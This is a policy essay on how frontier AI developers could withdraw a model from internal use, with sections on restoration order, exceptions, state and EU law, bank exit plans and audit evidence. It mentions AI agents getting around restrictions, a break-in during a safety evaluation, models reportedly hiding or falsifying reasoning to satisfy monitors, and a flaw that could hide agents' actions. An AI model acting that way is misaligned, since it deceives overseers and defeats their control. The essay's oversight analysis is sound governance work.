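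If the Control Room breaks down, frontier research jobs stop producing output. This is the safer choice, but it adds a new way for research to halt by accident. If the system failed twice a year for three hours each time, the developer would lose six hours of that research a year. That is a small loss compared with 11 days, but the failures would matter more if they led staff to look for ways to run jobs outside the Control Room.

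### Recording exceptions

Almost every withdrawal needs exceptions. Investigators may have to run the model to reproduce a fault, and security staff may need it to test the repairs, as OpenAI's did. There may also be good reason to keep a particular job running, such as a monitor with no substitute.

The developer should log each exception, recording the job, the tools it may use, who approved the exception and when it ends. It should then compare the log with the servers' records of calls to the model. If the servers record 120 jobs and the log lists only 90, then 30 jobs are running without permission. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have hidden agents' actions from monitoring, which is a reason not to rely on records that agents can influence.

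Exceptions for safety work need the same scrutiny as other exceptions because this work, despite its good purpose, can be among the most dangerous the model does. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a safety evaluation in which OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards to see what its models could do.

### Restoring one workload at a time

OpenAI's practice in August suggests an order for restoring use. It moved safety and alignment work into the new environment first, and ran smaller-scale training and evaluations under stricter controls while the largest run stayed on hold. Some small experimental runs were still on hold after the largest one had restarted, so the order wasn't strictly by size. The table shows a plan based on this order for an invented developer whose newest model got around a restriction. The conditions and the coding agents' place in the order are illustrative.

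| Workload | Condition for return | Permissions at first |
|---|---|---|
| Security tests of the repairs | Staff have isolated the test machines | Runs code, no internet |
| Alignment research | The jobs work in the new environment | Runs code, no internet |
| Coding agents for 50 staff | The monitor catches past failures that its designers never saw | Proposes changes for a person to approve |
| Small training runs | Monitoring covers every session | Runs code, no internet |
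| Coding agents for everyone | The 50 staff complete 10,000 sessions without a serious violation | Makes changes in low-risk code |
| Largest training run | The small runs go two weeks without a serious violation | Runs code, no internet |

The safety jobs in the table go first only because the later decisions depend on their results. They still get the same isolation as everything else.

Restoring the model one workload at a time also limits the effect of a mistake. If the repair fails, the developer finds out from 50 users and can withdraw the model again within the day. Each step also gives the developer evidence for the next one, whereas with a single return date for the whole company, it has none until everything is running.

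A lack of alerts can still be misleading. Mills reported claims by people with knowledge of the internal debates that the most advanced unreleased models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy monitors. If so, two weeks without an alert could mean that the model behaves well or that it has learned what the monitor looks for. It helps to plant tests of the monitor and to withhold the most dangerous permissions even after the other conditions are met, as OpenAI has done with internet access in training.

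Somebody also has to record which functions were not restored. Otherwise, staff may take "restored" to mean that everything works as before, and spend days on a job that needs a tool the model no longer has.

### Signs of a failing withdrawal

A withdrawal can fail while it is officially in force. The easiest sign to measure is a rise in the share of the model's former work that continues under exceptions. If that share grows from 3 percent on the second day to 8 percent on the sixth and 20 percent on the twelfth, and none of those jobs has met the conditions for return, the developer is restoring the model without having repaired it. The developer therefore needs to count exceptions separately from restored workloads, which the plan intends to increase.

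Another sign of commercial pressure is a return date taken from the product schedule. If the model's return depends on a condition such as "when the monitor passes the replay", nobody can know the date in advance. If managers announce that the model will be back on the 14th because a launch is due on the 20th, the people running the tests know which result everyone wants. The same pressure is at work if managers restore the model for the job closest to a launch before they restore it for safety work, or if they lower the pass mark after the model misses it.

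OpenAI's record on this is mixed but mostly favourable. Around the time it lifted the September pause, it was holding back the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later. OpenAI would hardly have accepted that delay if it let product plans decide everything. Bloomberg also noted that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, but the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI rushed it. Some employees at frontier companies told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, which is a reason to publish the conditions for a model's return before the tests begin.

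Work may also move somewhere less visible. Staff might load an older copy of the withdrawn model, or paste company code into a rival's chatbot. A fallback model may receive more work than its monitors can handle. These shifts can happen quickly. According to OpenAI's August figures, other models took up most of Astra's lost capacity within a week. If use of the withdrawn model drops sharply and nobody reports any delay, the developer should find out where the work went before concluding that the withdrawal caused no disruption.

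## What rules require and what outsiders can check

Most of what outsiders know about the withdrawals of 2026 comes from the companies that carried them out. Three American states and the European Union now have frontier AI laws that at least partly cover how developers use their own models. None of these laws requires a developer to show that it could withdraw a model from internal use, or to measure how much it depends on one.

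To withdraw a model safely, a developer has to be able to switch it off and keep essential work going without it. A company that can reliably switch off a model may still hesitate to do so if half its research would stop. Existing rules contain little about switching a model off and almost nothing about keeping work going without it.

| Rule | In effect from | Duties on internal use | Outside check | Duty to withdraw |
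|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Risk review before extensive use, three-monthly summaries | None required | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same | None required, but developers must register | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 (audits from 2028) | Much the same | Yearly independent audit | None |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models | Unsettled, possibly all the duties on models | The European Commission can evaluate models | Code only: use a model only if its risks are acceptable |

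### Three state laws

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally" (section 22757.12(a)(4)) and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use (subsection (a)(10)). Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk.

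A developer could do all this without mentioning dependence, because losing a fifth of research output does not count as a catastrophic risk under this law. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face caused no known injuries and no known damage on that scale, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer that withdraws a model over a lesser fault may not have to report the fault or the withdrawal.

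SB 53 requires companies to comply with their own frameworks, so a developer that put a withdrawal plan in its framework would have to follow it. But nothing requires a plan, and the developer could later remove it by publishing the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

California came closer to requiring developers to withdraw models in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the models they controlled, and to describe the conditions for one. They would have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, but not to show that their own safety work could continue.

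New York's governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that aligned the RAISE Act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The text published by the New York State Senate includes the same review before extensive internal use. Developers must update their frameworks as needed at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

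New York's regulator sets it apart. Large developers must register with the state's Department of Financial Services, which has broad power to make further rules. The department might be able to use that power to require withdrawal plans without a new law. It also supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience with companies that must prepare to lose a critical system.

Illinois enacted SB 315 on 7 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law uses the same core template as those of the other two states. It keeps California's definition of "deploy", which covers only models that a developer makes available to a third party, so developers don't have to publish the pre-deployment transparency report for a model that stays inside the company. They must still send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use and report critical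 safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

The Illinois law goes further than the others by requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on the auditor's access and publishing the results. But the auditor checks compliance with the act, so if a developer's framework contains no withdrawal plan, the auditor has no such plan to check.

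The penalties are also small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The hypothetical developer that spends $27 million a day on research spends $3 million in less than three hours, while a withdrawal that sets its research back 1.8 days wastes about $49 million. A bad public audit result might worry it more than the fine.

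### The European rules

It is still an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers models that only their developer uses. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, sets out an argument that it usually does:

1. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for their own use in the Union.
2. A model becomes part of a system when the company gives it tools, permissions and an interface, as most useful internal work requires.
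3. Recital 97, a passage in the Act's preamble, treats a model as "placed on the market" once its developer builds it into such a system and puts the system into service. The Act's duties on models then apply.

On this reading, the Act applies to an American developer when staff in its European offices use an internal coding agent. Keeping the agent out of those offices might not be enough to avoid this, because the Act also covers systems abroad whose output people use in the Union. The Act exempts scientific research, but Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow and doesn't cover work on commercial products.

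Recital 97 also exempts a model from the duties if it is used purely for internal processes "not essential for providing a product or a service to third parties" and the use doesn't affect people's rights. To rely on this exception, a developer would have to argue that its products didn't need the model. Anthropic could hardly argue this about Claude as a whole, which writes most of its code. A developer with a good fallback might argue it about its newest model, and a regulator would then have reason to ask for the evidence.

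Developers can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign agree to report some of the same information that a dependence inventory contains. Under Measure 7.1, a company's report on a model describes how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Under Measure 7.3, the company describes how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with help from other AI. Neither measure covers what would replace the model, how long the switch would take or how much work the company would lose.

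Regulators may not receive even this for a purely internal model. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026), Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper read the Code as requiring the detailed report only when a company places a model on the market. For other models, regulators would mostly see a general description of the company's safety process. But if Pistillo is right about Recital 97, building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, so the company should have to submit the detailed report.

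The Code also comes closest to imposing a duty to withdraw. Under Measure 4.2, signatories proceed with developing a model, selling it "and/or the use of the model" only if they find the risks acceptable. Read literally, this would require a signatory that found the risks unacceptable to stop its own staff from using the model. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but withdrawal there means keeping a product off the market, which need not affect use by the developer's staff. Neither text requires a company to show beforehand how quickly it could stop using a model, or what would happen to its monitoring if it did.

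### Gaps in the rules and proposals to fill them

Kwon and Casper found three gaps in the laws passed or proposed in 2025, and all three affect withdrawal.

The scope of the California and New York laws is unclear because both refer to "extensive" internal use without defining it. A company can't tell whether the test is how long it has used a model, how much it uses it, or how heavily it relies on the results. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could instead begin when a system does consequential work that "the organization relies on", which would make dependence a reason for oversight. They don't propose that the organisation show it could manage without the system.

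Companies also assess their models at fixed times, although internal models keep changing. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily through February, with no single change large enough to trigger a new disclosure. Dependence can grow in the same way, and a model can go from experiment to everyday reliance without any event that would prompt someone to write a withdrawal plan. At Anthropic, a plan from February 2026 would have been badly out of date by August, when Claude led about a quarter of the research.

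Regulators can't see for themselves how a developer uses a model internally. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, a customer's script recorded the failure within about a minute. But customers can't tell whether a developer has withdrawn an internal model or has only said so and left it running for some teams. The state laws require summaries but not the underlying data, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify the summaries in California or New York, though Illinois has since added an audit.

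Charnock and colleagues propose what developers should disclose about their internal models, covering capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. If a company can't answer everything, they would give priority to four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does it monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards does it use?
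- What share of changes to its training pipeline do human experts review, and how?

A company could answer the first of these with a withdrawal plan, but it could also answer by saying that it would alert its security team. Other items in the full list cover parts of dependence, such as the tasks that internal models do, how long they work without human direction, and their share of all internal inference. None covers what would happen if a model were gone. One more question would fill most of the gap: if the company withdrew the model today, what would take over each task, and when did the company last test that replacement?

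Charnock and colleagues want a new report after every significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They expect the first report to take the most work, because the company has to list its internal models before it can describe them. Adding a substitute and a switching time for each model would take more work, but the company needs the same information to withdraw a model.

### Voluntary commitments

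In September 2026 OpenAI proposed using safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a specified activity is acceptably safe. A safety case doesn't have to mention withdrawal, but many will rely on it. If a developer argues that its agents are safe because staff can stop them within minutes, it should have to show that staff have done so. The argument is also weaker if stopping the agents would halt the company's monitoring or half of its research, because managers might delay giving the order.

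Charnock and colleagues cite a proposal to update a developer's risk report whenever something invalidates its last safety case. Growing dependence on the model could invalidate a safety case even if the model stayed the same. The part of a safety case that covers dependence would be fairly easy to check, because a reviewer can time a shutdown, which is much simpler than establishing whether a model is hiding its goals.

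Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged that month to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Nuclear power provides a precedent. Kwon and Casper point out that the American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data. An evaluator inside a developer could watch a drill or compare a withdrawal order with server records the same afternoon.

Evaluators have already found problems on shorter visits. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. The value of embedded evaluators will depend on whether they can choose what to inspect and publish results the company dislikes. The pledges concern access, so they don't oblige either company to have a withdrawal plan for the evaluators to inspect.

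The White House accord of 29 September, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed, has the same limitation. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, and it has no legal force. A company could include a withdrawal plan in its internal controls, which would allow its auditor to test the plan, or the company could leave withdrawal out.

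### How banks plan to leave a supplier

Financial regulators have written rules for a similar problem. Banks rely on outside companies for cloud computing, payments and fraud detection, and a bank that can't leave a failing supplier may be unable to serve its customers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires financial firms to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. Firms must identify alternatives and write transition plans, which they must test sufficiently and review periodically.

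Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, has expected much the same for important outsourcing since March 2022. It distinguishes a planned exit, such as a change of supplier at the end of a contract, from a stressed exit, such as the supplier's sudden collapse. Withdrawing a model for safety reasons is much more like a stressed exit.

The table compares the parts of such a plan for an invented bank and an invented developer.

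| Part of the plan | Bank leaving a payments supplier | Developer withdrawing its newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The supplier becomes insolvent or has repeated outages | Staff confirm a violation, or can't rule one out by a deadline |
| Work to protect | Customers' payments, with at most four hours' interruption | Monitoring of other agents, with at most five minutes' interruption |
| Substitute | A second supplier or the bank's own system | A fallback model, people or another developer's model |
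| What has to move | Customer records and software | Instructions, tool permissions and half-finished jobs |
| Who decides | A named executive | A named executive who doesn't run the delayed projects |
| Test | A trial move of some payments | A drill with one team |

The most useful idea to borrow comes from British regulators, who ask banks to set the longest disruption that each important service can tolerate and to show that they can stay within it. A developer could do the same for the few workloads that keep others safe. It wouldn't need limits for drafting emails or for most experiments, so the plan could stay short.

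Even a long-prepared exit can go wrong. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers from computer systems run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. The data arrived intact, but the platform failed immediately, and the bank did not return to normal until December. Regulators fined it £48.65 million in 2022. This is another reason for a developer to run real work on its fallback before withdrawing a model.

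### Where the comparison fails

A bank's contract with an outside supplier can give the bank a transition period and require the supplier to help it leave. A developer withdrawing its own model has no such contract. The people who maintain the model may be colleagues of those who want to keep it, and one manager may be able to restore access with a message. Financial rules do cover suppliers within the same corporate group, and the PRA warns firms not to treat them as inherently less risky, but even those suppliers are usually separate legal entities with written agreements.

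The developer also has some advantages as its own supplier. It owns the weights of its older models, so nobody else can retire the models it would fall back on. It can see every call to the model, whereas a bank often has to trust its supplier's figures.

Exit plans in finance also have a different purpose, which is to protect customers by keeping a service going. When a developer withdraws a dangerous model, stopping some of the work may be what protects the public, and the delay to research is mainly the company's own loss. If a regulator copied the financial rules, a developer could pass by keeping everything running under exceptions. A test for developers therefore has to measure both how completely use of the model stops and how much safety work continues.

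Another difficulty is that a developer's substitutes may be its own older models, which may share the newest one's fault. A bank can usually choose a second supplier whose systems have little in common with the first's. An auditor should therefore ask which faults the developer's plan assumes.

### What an auditor could ask for

An auditor can check whether the company could withdraw a model without judging whether the model is safe. Five pieces of evidence would answer most of that question.

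| Evidence | How to check it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence inventory | Pick callers at random from the servers' records and look for them in the inventory | It lists every workload but only guesses the losses |
| Time needed to withdraw | Order an unannounced withdrawal from one low-risk workload and time it | It leaves out the time taken to decide |
| Latest drill result | Read the original logs and talk to the team | The team knew the date or had easy work that day |
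| Fallback capacity | Move part of the real work to the fallback for an hour | It counts servers that customers are using |
| List of exceptions | Compare the list with calls to the model after the last withdrawal | Old exceptions never expire |

Checking a small sample of callers can reveal gaps in an inventory, but finding none doesn't prove the inventory is good. If an auditor picks 30 callers and finds all of them in the inventory, as many as 10 percent of all callers could still be missing. With 300 callers and no gaps, the limit falls to about 1 percent. The sample should include rare callers with wide permissions, which a random choice would probably miss.

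The time needed to withdraw a model is the time it takes to decide, stop the model and restart essential work. OpenAI's Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but the order may come up to an hour after the first sign of trouble, because OpenAI allows 30 minutes to issue an alert and another 30 for staff to show that the alert is false. The auditor should record when the last job stopped as well as the average stopping time. If 990 of 1,000 jobs stop within a minute and the other ten run for six hours, the average is under five minutes, even though an agent among those ten could do a great deal of damage.

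A developer that has never withdrawn a model will have an empty list of exceptions. The auditor can instead ask which jobs the company would exempt and who would approve the exemptions. If half the workloads are candidates for exemption, the company can't really withdraw the model, however quickly it can switch off the rest.

### Confidentiality and burden

Developers have good reasons not to publish all of this. An inventory would show rivals how a company trains its models and show attackers which systems lose monitoring when a model goes offline. Charnock and colleagues recommend short public summaries, with the details going to regulators and trusted reviewers through secure channels. The public version could give the date of the last drill, whether the company passed and how long it took to stop the model.

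The state laws already protect confidential material. California exempts reports on internal use from its public records law and lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, as long as they explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Charnock and colleagues also mention the danger that a misaligned model could use details of the safeguards to evade them. The company should therefore keep the withdrawal plan, and above all the date of the next drill, where its AI agents can't read them.

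The burden would be modest for a company of this size. In the earlier example, a one-day drill for a team of 40 engineers takes up about 9 engineer-days of work. Four drills a year would take up 36, or roughly 0.4 percent of the team's working time, and perhaps twice that if switching goes badly. Company staff would also need to answer the auditor's questions and retrieve logs. Applying the requirement only to companies above California's $500 million revenue threshold would exempt small companies, few of which have research that could stop if they lost one internal model.

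### Plans that exist only on paper

A company can write a convincing plan that nobody could carry out. Compulsory disclosure may encourage this. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies under pressure to publish may avoid examining their own practices too closely, in case they find something they would have to disclose. Similarly, a developer that must report every failed drill has a reason to make its drills easy.

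Regulators could reduce that temptation by penalising companies for missing or false results, but not for honest failures that they then repair. California already forbids a company from making materially false statements about how it is following its framework, unless it makes them reasonably and in good faith. Letting the auditor choose the day and workload for a drill would also help, as would protecting staff who report that a drill was staged. However, California's whistleblower rules cover only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents.

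A successful drill shows that the company can withdraw a model, but not that its leaders would order a withdrawal that threatened a launch. The auditor can get some evidence on this by asking for every occasion in the past year when staff proposed a withdrawal, what the company decided and how long it took. If the record shows 12 proposals and no withdrawals, all 12 may have been false alarms, so the auditor should read the reasons for each decision and check whether they concern the danger or the schedule.
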